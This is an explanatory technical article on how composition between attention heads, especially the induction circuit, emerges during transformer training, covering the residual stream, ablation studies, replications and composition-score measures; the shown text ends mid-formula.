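# How composition between attention heads emerges during transformer training

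## Attention heads, composition and the induction circuit

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to lower the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The network consists of stacked layers containing attention heads, small components that move information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, but a head in a later layer can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. When it does, the two heads compose.

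The transformer architecture allows attention heads to compose, but weights start out random, so whether two particular heads come to work together depends on training. Researchers study how this happens in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from a network's weights and activations which algorithm it runs. Most of the evidence concerns one pair of heads, the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. After A B ... A, it raises the probability of B. Language models acquire this circuit during a short period early in training known as the phase change.

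### The residual stream

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Ordinary transformers also have feed-forward layers, or MLPs, which process each position separately. The analysis starts from the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers representing the token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

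Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early head writes stays there unless a later component writes its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore share the stream without affecting each other if the second reads from different directions than the first writes to. Composition requires these directions to overlap, and the weights have to acquire that overlap during training.

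### What a single head computes

At each position, called the destination, an attention head can use that position and all earlier ones as sources. The head computes a query, $W_Q x_d$, from the residual stream vector $x_d$ at the destination. It computes a key, $W_K x_s$, and a value, $W_V x_s$, from the vector $x_s$ at each source. The attention score for a source is the dot product of the query and that source's key. A softmax exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one, which gives the attention weights $A_{d,s}$. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination.

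Elhage and colleagues regroup the four matrices into two pairs:

$$\text{score}(d,s) = x_d^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

$$\text{output}(d) = \sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Implementations also divide the score by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument. The first line is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second contains the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and what effect the copy has. Keys, queries and values never need to appear separately. The query matrix, for example, matters only through its product with the key matrix.

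The split causes some of a model's mistakes, because once a head attends to a source token, what it copies depends only on that token, not on the destination. Suppose a head in a one-layer model has learned that after an earlier "keep", "in" is likely to be followed by "mind" and "at" by "bay". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and each time it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. So the model also raises the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights of their one-layer models.

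### Three ways for heads to compose

A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, which gives an earlier head three ways to influence it.

In K-composition, the later head's keys contain information that an earlier head wrote at the source position. The standard example of an earlier head is a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one and copies information from it. Each position then holds information about the token before it, so a later head can select a position based on that preceding token.

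In Q-composition, the earlier head's output at the destination position becomes part of the later head's query. For instance, an earlier head may attend from the current token to a previous copy of the same token and bring back that copy's position in the text. With that position in its query, the later head can choose where to attend relative to it.

V-composition changes the information a later head moves without changing where that head attends. If a previous-token head in layer one moves information from position 3 to position 4, a previous-token head in layer two can then move it from position 4 to position 5. The information has moved two places, although neither head attends two places back. The pair acts as a single unit, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its OV matrix is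 the product of their OV matrices. They often see heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two tokens back, and suggest virtual heads as a possible reason.

Two heads joined by V-composition act like another attention head, called a virtual head, because together they still only move information between positions. K- and Q-composition let one head's output change where another head attends, which no single head can do. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, removing every path through the OV circuits of two heads in succession had a small effect on the loss. They speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models, since the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

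### The induction circuit on five tokens

K-composition was the kind that mattered in that model, and the induction circuit used it. Suppose the model is reading the sequence X A B C A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens. It has just read the second A and must predict the next token. The only hint in the text is that B followed A last time.

In the first layer, a previous-token head at every position attends one place back and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, in directions separate from those that hold the position's own token. In the second layer, the induction head runs at the last position. Its query comes from the embedding of the current token, A, and its keys come from the directions the previous-token head wrote to.

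| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head | Does the key match the query "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | none (no predecessor) | no |
| 2 | A | predecessor X | no |
| 3 | B | predecessor A | yes |
| 4 | C | predecessor B | no |
| 5 | A | predecessor C | no |

Position 3 gets the highest score, so nearly all the attention goes there. The head's OV circuit then reads the token's own embedding at position 3, which is B, and writes to position 5 a vector that raises the logit of B. The head selects position 3 because its predecessor was A, without using the token at position 3 itself, and the OV circuit copies that token without using the predecessor. The procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works on pairs that never appeared in training. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to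 the first token of the text, a special start marker, and contribute nothing.

Written out, with $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the embeddings of A and B, the part of the score that the last A gives to position 3 through this route is

$$e_A^{\top}\; W_{QK}^{\text{induction}}\; W_{OV}^{\text{previous}}\; e_A .$$

For position 4 the last factor is $e_B$ instead of $e_A$. The circuit works if the product of the two middle matrices is large when the tokens on either side are the same and small when they differ. One of those matrices belongs to the induction head and the other to the previous-token head, so the result depends on both. This makes the circuit's formation puzzling, because recording each token's predecessor and reading that record in a key are useful for induction only when both are present.

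Elhage and colleagues tested this account on the weights. A matrix that matches identical tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and so should an OV circuit that copies tokens. All the induction heads in their model lay at the extreme positive end on both measures. They noted that the test might be circular, since they had first noticed these heads by the strength of their K-composition, but replied that a strong link between two heads could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. Their original diagram of which heads compose contained a software error, and the corrected one shows that two of the induction heads also compose with a head that attends to the last several tokens.

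The follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), includes outside support from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose group had trained its own two-layer attention-only models. These usually contained a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second, often one of each. The group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much this recovered of the loss increase caused by ablating (removing) the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to cover matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

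### Why one ordinary layer cannot do it

Olsson and colleagues explain in a footnote why a first-layer head cannot be an induction head. An induction head must choose which token to attend to based on the token before it, but an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it connects. In a first layer, those vectors contain only each token's own embedding and perhaps its position. In the sequence X A B C A, the vector at B therefore contains the identity of B and perhaps its position, but no information that A came before it.

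One can turn this into a small proof. Compare two sequences:

- A B X C A
- X B A C A

In both sequences, B is second, C is fourth and the final A is fifth. The earlier A was followed by B in the first sequence and by C in the second, so an induction head at the final A should attend to B in the first and to C in the second. But a first-layer head gives B the same score in both sequences, and likewise C, because the tokens and positions involved are the same. After the softmax, the ratio of the attention on B to the attention on C depends only on the difference between their scores, so it is also the same in both sequences. A head that attends more to B than to C in one sequence therefore does so in the other. This holds for any weights, whether or not the head has access to positions.

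One-layer models learn something cruder. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads in these models as tables of skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together raise or lower the probability of some next token. Much of this is copying. In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of 12 heads mainly raised the probability of the token they attended to, at places where that token was generally plausible. Such a head can repeat an earlier word, but it does not take into account what came before that word the last time it appeared.

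The key at B lacks only the identity of the preceding token. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier head supplies it, but any other mechanism that did so would remove the need for a second layer.

### The second route, through positions

An earlier head can also help by contributing to a later head's query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with a psychological model of how people recall word lists, and also compares the two routes.

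In the second route, on the same sequence X A B C A, a duplicate-token head in the first layer attends from position 5 to the earlier A at position 2. It copies that token's position but not its identity, so the stream at position 5 now contains both "A" and something equivalent to "2". The induction head in the second layer uses this position information to build its query. Its QK matrix shifts the position forward by one, so a query built from 2 matches the key at position 3. The head attends to B and copies it as before. This is Q-composition, because the later head's query depends on the earlier head's output. Olsson and colleagues call it a pointer-arithmetic mechanism and report evidence of it in GPT-2.

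With some position encodings, a matrix can easily perform the shift by one. For example, if the model represents positions by sines and cosines of different frequencies, moving one place along the text is a rotation, which a matrix can perform.

Whether a model can take this route depends on how it encodes position. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to the token embedding at the bottom of the network, so the residual stream contains positions and an OV circuit can copy them from one place to another. The models that Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues trained add positional information only when a head computes its queries and keys, and never put it into the stream. Heads in these models can still attend to the preceding token, since that requires position only in the query and the key, but they cannot pass positions on because the values contain none. Rotary attention, a popular scheme, has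 the same property. Such models cannot use the positional version of Q-composition, so their induction circuits naturally take the K-composition form.

The two routes need different first heads, so a study that follows only previous-token heads through training would miss the first stage of a Q-composition circuit. In both routes, the induction head at the second A attends to B, so its attention pattern does not reveal which route produced it. More elaborate heads may also combine the two routes. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads often match several preceding tokens, and that as the heads grow more sophisticated, earlier heads shift information on the query side as well as the key side.

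### Three scores for following the circuit

Reading a circuit off the weights is feasible in a two-layer model without MLPs but very hard in a large one, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The test uses random tokens because in ordinary prose a plain copying head could pick the right word just because it was plausible. Most studies of how induction heads form track prefix matching, along with one score for the earlier head in the circuit and one for the whole model.

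The previous-token score is the average attention that a head pays from each position to the position just before it. Olsson and colleagues compute each score on ten samples of text like the training data. Computing it on random tokens instead would prevent word statistics from inflating it.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives, at a repeated token, to the position an induction head should attend to. In X A B C A, that position is B. Olsson and colleagues define the score using attention to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", which read literally means X, the token before the first A. The next sentence of their definition gives the intended target, the token that induction would predict. According to the paper's change log, the earlier text referred to tokens "preceded by the current token", which fits B, but a correction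 in September 2022 replaced it. Tom Lieberum, who looked for induction heads in publicly available models, writes in a comment on the paper that the head attends to the previous B when reading the last A.

Li and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a formula. Let $T_{d,s}$ be 1 if source $s$ lies before destination $d$ and the token at $s-1$ is the same as the token at $d$, and 0 otherwise. The score is

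$$\frac{\sum_{d,s} A_{d,s}\, T_{d,s}}{\sum_{d,s} A_{d,s}} .$$

The index $s-1$ makes B the target. A score for attention to the earlier A would instead measure the behaviour of the duplicate-token head at the start of the Q-composition route, and an induction head would score low on it.

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens repeated four times, with a start marker in front. Li and colleagues use 100 common English tokens in random order, repeated once. They say a perfect head scores 1, but their formula as written gives 1 only if one leaves out the first copy. Tokens in that copy have no target yet, but the head's attention there still counts in the denominator.

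Neither attention score indicates whether a head improves the model's predictions. For that, Olsson and colleagues use the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that gains from context predicts late tokens better than early ones, so its score is negative, and a larger gain makes it more negative. (In one passage they subtract the other way round, which flips the sign.) They describe the choice of 500 and 50 as somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token is near the end of their 512-token texts, and by the 50th a model has seen enough text to identify things like the language and the kind of document.

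The in-context learning score is the difference between two losses, so it does not change when a model improves equally at both points. It also reflects every use of context, including picking up a text's topic or style, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A change in the score is therefore not enough on its own to show that induction heads are responsible.

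## What language models show while induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked how these scores changed during training by computing them on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals. Their study covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, while the model was becoming much better at using context. Later studies of how composition emerges mostly start from this observation.

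### The models and their checkpoints

Most of the 34 models are small, with 1 to 6 layers and 12 heads per layer, and only some have MLPs. Olsson and colleagues trained each of these on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 million tokens. They trained a second set on internet books to check whether the results depended on the data. A few more small models use smeared keys, a change to the architecture that lets a single layer form an induction head.

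The six larger models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Each has only 14 or 15 checkpoints, at training steps that double from one checkpoint to the next. One checkpoint falls at 2.15 billion tokens. The next two fall at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens in the four smallest of these models. They come later in the two largest, which processed more tokens per step after the 2.15 billion mark.

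### What changes together

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before it, the loss is less than 0.15 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms) lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterwards, it is about 0.4 nats lower. This means that, as a geometric average, the model gives the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th before the phase change, and about 1.5 times as much afterwards.

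The gap then stays near 0.4 for the rest of training. It is about the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, and choosing positions other than 50 and 500 changes little. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so subtracting the loss at the 50th token removes it.

In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads jump, and the loss curve shows a bump, a short stretch in which the loss falls visibly faster than just before or after. Elsewhere in training, the curve only flattens. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so learning most abilities that people care about, such as arithmetic, would not visibly change it. The bump must therefore come from a widespread change in the model's predictions.

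One-layer models never form induction heads, their in-context learning score barely improves, and their loss curve has no bump. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first diverge from the one-layer model's at the bump.

Olsson and colleagues compared losses on individual tokens before and after the window to see which predictions change. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the name "The Dursleys" occurs several times, and the models get much better at predicting its last piece, "leys". They get worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" and the models now predict it again. A circuit that completes A B ... A with B would cause both changes. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that one paragraph is only an illustration. They also recorded every checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and reduced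 these lists to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the numbers vary most. In the resulting plot, every model's path through training turns sharply in the window, except the one-layer model's.

### Two ways to remove a head

Timing alone cannot show that induction heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from the small models, one at a time, at successive checkpoints. They used two procedures that treat composition very differently.

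A full ablation replaces a head's output with zeros and runs the rest of the model as usual. Every head in a later layer then computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream without that output, so its attention pattern may change.

A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. In the first, researchers run the intact model on the text and save all its attention patterns. In the second, they replace one head's output with zeros but force every later head to use its attention pattern from the first run. Removing the head can then affect only the values that later heads move.

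In the sequence X A B C A, the previous-token head records at position 3 that the preceding token was A. Full ablation removes this record, so the induction head's query matches no key, the head attends elsewhere, and the model no longer predicts B. Under pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head uses its saved attention pattern, so it still attends to position 3 and copies B from the token's own embedding. The prediction hardly changes, so the measured effect of the previous-token head is close to zero, although the circuit cannot work without it.

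Pattern-preserving ablation keeps later heads' attention patterns fixed, so it cannot measure K- and Q-composition, which act by changing those patterns. It can detect V-composition and a head's direct contribution to the output. Comparing the two ablations of the same head would show how much of its effect passes through later attention patterns, but not which later head is responsible.

Olsson and colleagues based their main charts on the pattern-preserving version because its results are easier to interpret. With the attention patterns fixed, an attention-only model is a sum of separate terms, apart from a rescaling at the end, so removing a head amounts to subtracting the terms that contain it.

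### What the ablations found

In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from context or by ordinary means, so context makes more of a difference when an ablation damages the latter.

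They also tested whether removing a head undoes the phase change. For each model, they subtracted the 10,000 token losses at the start of the window from those at the end to get the direction in which the model's predictions moved. Removing an induction head shifted the losses in the opposite direction. However, in the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head develops in the second half of training, and removing it has a similar effect. They list this among their unexplained findings.

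Models with MLPs are harder to interpret because an MLP may combine the outputs of several heads, and the effects of removing each head then no longer add up to the effect of removing them all. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. In any model, removing a head may also have little effect if another head does similar work.

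Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium for small models with MLPs. They did not ablate the larger models because the compute required grows faster than model size, so their evidence for those models is mainly correlational.

### How much the timing can bear

The larger models have few checkpoints, which limits how much one can conclude from changes that appear simultaneous. For the four smaller models in this group, only one checkpoint, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls inside the window. If the prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score both change between two consecutive checkpoints, one can't tell which changed first, or whether they changed a billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues note that co-occurrence is weaker evidence with only 15 points in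 time.

The small models have about forty checkpoints in a window of two billion tokens, which is enough to compare timing closely. But Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and within each dataset every model received the same text in the same order, so a particular stretch of the data could have triggered the phase change in all of them at the same point. The runs on books partly address this concern, since they showed the same pattern on different text.

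The training schedule is another possible confounder. In the paper's technical notes, the small models' phase change occurs at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion given in the main text. The earlier range overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up, the first 1.5 billion tokens, during which training gradually increases the size of each weight update. The one-layer models went through the same warm-up without a phase change, so the warm-up cannot produce one by itself, though it may affect when one happens. At about 5 billion tokens, a reduction in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, caused a small visible change in every small model's loss curve, but this was too late to explain their phase change.

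These observations give a better date for the induction head than for the whole circuit. The charts of heads over training plot prefix-matching scores and a measure that Olsson and colleagues compute from the QK weights, but not previous-token scores, so they do not show whether the previous-token head formed before the window or during it.

### How closely trained heads follow the two-head account

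In Redwood Research's replication, idealised attention patterns recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head but only about three quarters for the induction head. Adam Scherlis also reported that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit.

Redwood's later write-up, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes a stricter test on a two-layer attention-only model with 8 heads per layer. In causal scrubbing, researchers first state which inputs to each component matter. They then feed the component those inputs from the real text and everything else from an unrelated text, and measure how much of its performance the model keeps. Redwood measured performance only at tokens after which induction tends to help. When both of the model's induction heads received an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages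 below are the share of that increase that each hypothesis recovers.

| What the induction heads may use | Keys | Queries | Values | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys from the previous-token head, queries and values from the tokens' own embeddings | 79% | 51% | 90% | 35% |
| The same, plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 86% | 76% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with keys and queries drawing on the last three tokens | 91% | 87% | 97% | 76% |
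| The same, with the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads left intact for keys and queries | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |

The textbook circuit, in the first row, recovers only about a third of the difference. Its weakest part is the query, which it takes straight from the current token's embedding. In this model, half the effect disappears when the first-layer heads cannot contribute to it. Three of those heads attend mostly to the current token and its earlier copies, and so change how the residual stream represents that token. When the researchers replaced these three heads' attention with attention to the current token alone and kept the other restrictions of the third row, they still recovered 86% of the difference.

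The result suggests that an induction head in a trained model composes with several earlier heads at once, through its queries as well as its keys. Following a single pair of heads during training therefore captures only part of the composition that forms. The result is consistent with the 99% figure, which came from idealising one head's attention while the rest of the model ran normally.

### Where in the model induction heads appear

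In the small attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads form in the last layer. In small models with MLPs, they appear more in the second-to-last layer once the model has five or six layers. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them are in the first half of the network. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, Tom Lieberum found candidate induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards.

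The circuit needs only one earlier layer, so its mechanism does not restrict it to a particular depth. In a larger model, later layers can use an induction head's output, which allows chains of composition longer than two steps. Some induction heads in the 40-layer model do more than copy. One attends from a word in a translated sentence to the word in the original that should be translated next, although on random tokens it matches prefixes as an ordinary induction head does.

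### Replications in 2025 and 2026

The same jump appears in models that Anthropic did not train. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) investigated why language models stop becoming better predictors of human reading times partway through training. They measured prefix matching on a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. In Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints, the score jumped after about 2 billion training tokens. In small GPT-2 models that they trained, it jumped after about 64 million. The in-context learning score improved after the jump.

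Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, partly address the lack of repeated runs in the original study. They trained two-layer GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text and repeated six of the configurations with three random seeds each. The point at which induction heads emerged varied little between seeds. The models' accuracy at completing the pattern rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score, probably because accuracy improves only once B becomes the most likely token, while a head can raise B's probability long before that.

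In the preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three open models with roughly a billion active parameters each. Xu counted a head as an induction head when its attention to the induction target was more than 50 times its average attention elsewhere. In Pythia 1B, this ratio for the strongest induction head was about 4 at 1.1 billion training tokens and 172 at the next checkpoint Xu examined, at 6.3 billion. OLMo 1B had induction heads by about 10 billion tokens, but that date is uncertain because Xu also lists one of the model's three final heads as already found at 2 billion. OLMoE, which activates only part of its network for each token, already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint.

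| Study | Models | When induction heads appear (tokens) | Checkpoints near that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small, 1 to 6 layers | about 1–3 billion | every 50 million |
| Olsson and colleagues | Window given for all models | about 2.5–5 billion | in most larger models, 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Pythia | about 2 billion | 1, 2 and 4 billion |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | Small GPT-2 | about 64 million | doubling each time |
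| Xu | Pythia 1B | between 1.1 and 6.3 billion | 1.1 and 6.3 billion |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | by about 10 billion | 2, 10 and 23 billion |
| Xu | OLMoE | by 20 billion | none before 20 billion |

Estimates of when induction heads form in Pythia agree with each other and are close to the original range. In the small GPT-2 models, the heads form after far fewer tokens, largely because batch size and context length affect when they form. But they form abruptly wherever checkpoints are frequent enough to show it.

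Xu's counts of previous-token heads don't show which part of the induction circuit forms first. OLMo had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens but didn't reach 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. An induction circuit needs only one previous-token head, and we can't tell when the first one formed from when the thirtieth did.

### Other heads that may compose in the same window

As an alternative explanation of their findings, Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change may be the point at which a model learns to pass information between layers through the residual stream. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and other composing heads that form at the same time could account for some of the improvement in in-context learning. They consider this most plausible in large models, on which they ran no ablations and which have enough heads for forms of K- and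 Q-composition that small models cannot support.

Some later evidence is compatible with this. Aoyama and Wilcox also tracked heads whose attention links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads and induction heads both emerged around when the models' fit to human reading times peaked. But a head can follow a grammatical relation without using another head's output, so the timing of the grammatical heads does not show that they compose with other heads.

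Some kinds of specialised attention develop after this window. Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMo and OLMoE, sinks made up half of all heads only at 264 and 419 billion tokens, more than ten times later than the induction heads. Even if the phase change marks a general step in learning to compose, it does not include all the ways attention specialises.

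*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) challenges a causal reading more directly by comparing ordinary training with HAPAX, a modified procedure that weakens the incentive to copy. With ordinary training, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of 128 heads rose suddenly to above 80% and then declined. With HAPAX, only one head scored above 80%, and six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to. The models trained with HAPAX still acquired abstractive in-context learning, in which the answer is not in the text to be copied. Some in-context learning can therefore develop without an abrupt jump in prefix matching.

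The experiment does not rule out the alternative explanation, because heads in the HAPAX models may have composed in ways that prefix matching does not detect. A pair of heads that composes for a purpose other than induction can form during the phase change without raising the prefix-matching score.

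## Composition scores measured from checkpoint to checkpoint

The composition score measures how much the directions a later head reads from overlap with those an earlier head writes to. It is computed from the weights, so researchers can calculate it at any checkpoint without running the model on text. Unlike prefix matching, it can detect composition regardless of its purpose. It can also show a connection growing between two heads even when that connection has no visible effect on the model's predictions.

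### How to calculate the score

Elhage and colleagues multiply a matrix with which the later head reads the stream by the OV matrix of the earlier head, and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. With $h_1$ for the earlier head and $h_2$ for the later one, the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert M\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

The size of a matrix here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The reading matrix $M$ depends on the kind of composition.

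| Kind of composition | Reading matrix $M$ | Where the earlier head's output enters |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ | the source position, through the key |
| Q-composition | $W_{QK}^{h_2\top}$ | the destination position, through the query |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ | the source position, through the value |

For K-composition, the product $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ sets the attention score in the induction circuit. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output is at the destination, on the other side of $W_{QK}$, so the Q-composition row uses the transpose.

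Dividing by the two norms makes the score independent of the overall size of the weights, so it stays the same if training doubles every weight in a head. The score ranges from 0, when the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes to, to 1, which it reaches only when each matrix uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

### Chance level

Two heads with unrelated weights do not score 0. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking down a matrix, shows what they score instead. It describes $M$ as reading a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the earlier head's OV matrix as writing to perpendicular directions $u_j$ with strengths $b_j$. If all the direction vectors have length 1, the square of the composition score is

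$$C^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i^2\, b_j^2\, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} a_i^2\, b_j^2}$$

This is an average of the squared cosines between every direction the later head reads from and every direction the earlier head writes to, weighted so that the strongest directions count most.

In a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so two random directions have a squared cosine of $1/d$ on average. Two unrelated random heads therefore have a composition score of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, whatever their strengths. This is 0.063 for 256 dimensions and 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

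The score can also be low for heads that overlap completely. Suppose two heads of size 32 use the same 32-dimensional subspace, each with equal strength in every direction. Of the 1,024 pairs of directions, 32 coincide and the rest are perpendicular, so the average squared cosine is 1/32 and the score is its square root, 0.18. In a 256-dimensional stream, that is less than three times the score of two unrelated heads.

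Elhage and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs of heads in their trained two-layer model scored well below that average, so trained heads mostly use less of each other's output than chance would give. The meaning of a rise in composition score during training therefore depends on where the score starts. Because initial weights are random, every pair in a 256-dimensional stream starts near 0.063, before any connection has formed. A pair that later climbs from 0.03 to 0.06 has only returned to about that level.

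The average chance score is not enough to judge a single pair, because chance scores can vary a lot. If two random heads of size 32 use all their directions equally, their score almost always falls between 0.060 and 0.065. If each head puts nearly all its strength into one direction, the score is the absolute cosine between two random directions and exceeds 0.12 about one time in twenty. In a two-layer model with 8 heads per layer, about three of the 64 pairs would then exceed 0.12 by chance. Heads often concentrate on fewer directions as they specialise, so the range of scores that chance can explain may widen during training.

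### Counting shared dimensions

A composition score can also change when the shared directions stay the same. In the example of the two heads with a common 32-dimensional subspace, the score rises from 0.18 to 0.51 if half of each head's total squared strength becomes concentrated in the same direction within that subspace.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, criticise the score for this sensitivity to strength. They also found that its values change substantially under routine preprocessing, in which researchers rewrite a model's weights in a simpler form before analysing them. Their alternative, the projection kernel, uses only the subspaces. One is the subspace that the earlier head's output matrix can write to, and the other is the subspace that the later head's key, query or value matrix can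 read. To compare them, one finds the pair of directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. One then finds the closest pair perpendicular to those, and continues until the dimensions run out. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles:

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

where $m$ is the head size. If the two subspaces have some axes in common and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is the number of common axes, so one can read the value as a number of shared dimensions. It is also what the composition score becomes when every strength is equal, after multiplying by $m$ and squaring.

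Random heads also score above zero on this measure by chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate distribution for these scores, with mean $m^2/d$. For heads of size $m = 32$ in $d = 256$ dimensions, the mean is 4 shared dimensions and the standard deviation is about 0.15. The table compares the two measures for heads of this size.

| Relation between the two heads | Composition score | Projection kernel |
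|---|---|---|
| The later head reads nothing the earlier head writes | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated random weights | 0.063 | 4 |
| Same subspace, all directions equally strong | 0.18 | 32 |
| Same subspace, half of each head's squared strength in one common direction | 0.51 | 32 |
| One common direction with half of each head's squared strength, the rest random | 0.50 | 4.8 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the projection kernel and the composition score for the top two previous-token heads and the top two induction heads in a trained two-layer attention-only model. The projection kernel was high for the strongest induction head paired with either previous-token head, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs, and it was relatively higher for many of the others. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree broadly across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations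 between 0.84 and 0.89, but they don't agree among the pairs that rank in the top 3% on either measure, which are the pairs a researcher looking for circuits would pick out.

They tested which ranking is more useful on a circuit that other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. The circuit determines which of two people a sentence should name at its end. For K-composition, the projection kernel picked out heads from this circuit with an average precision of about 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the composition score. They note that the test covers one task and that the composition score may capture relationships absent from this circuit.

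As the last row of the table shows, two heads that communicate strongly through a single direction look barely different from random heads under the projection kernel, because it gives directions a head hardly uses the same weight as its most important one. A rise in both measures over training is therefore better evidence of a new connection than a rise in either alone. Yamagiwa and colleagues also warn against treating their random distribution as a strict test, since even the least structured comparisons in GPT-2 small have a different spread. For one model followed through training, its first checkpoint and its uninvolved pairs of heads provide a more direct comparison.

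### Overlap and matching

Neither measure shows what the later head does with the information it reads. Flipping the sign of every entry in the earlier head's OV matrix leaves both unchanged, but an induction head that attended to positions preceded by A when reading A would now avoid them.

A different number, computed from the same weights, does capture this. With $W_E$ for the matrix of token embeddings, the product

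$$W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\, W_E$$

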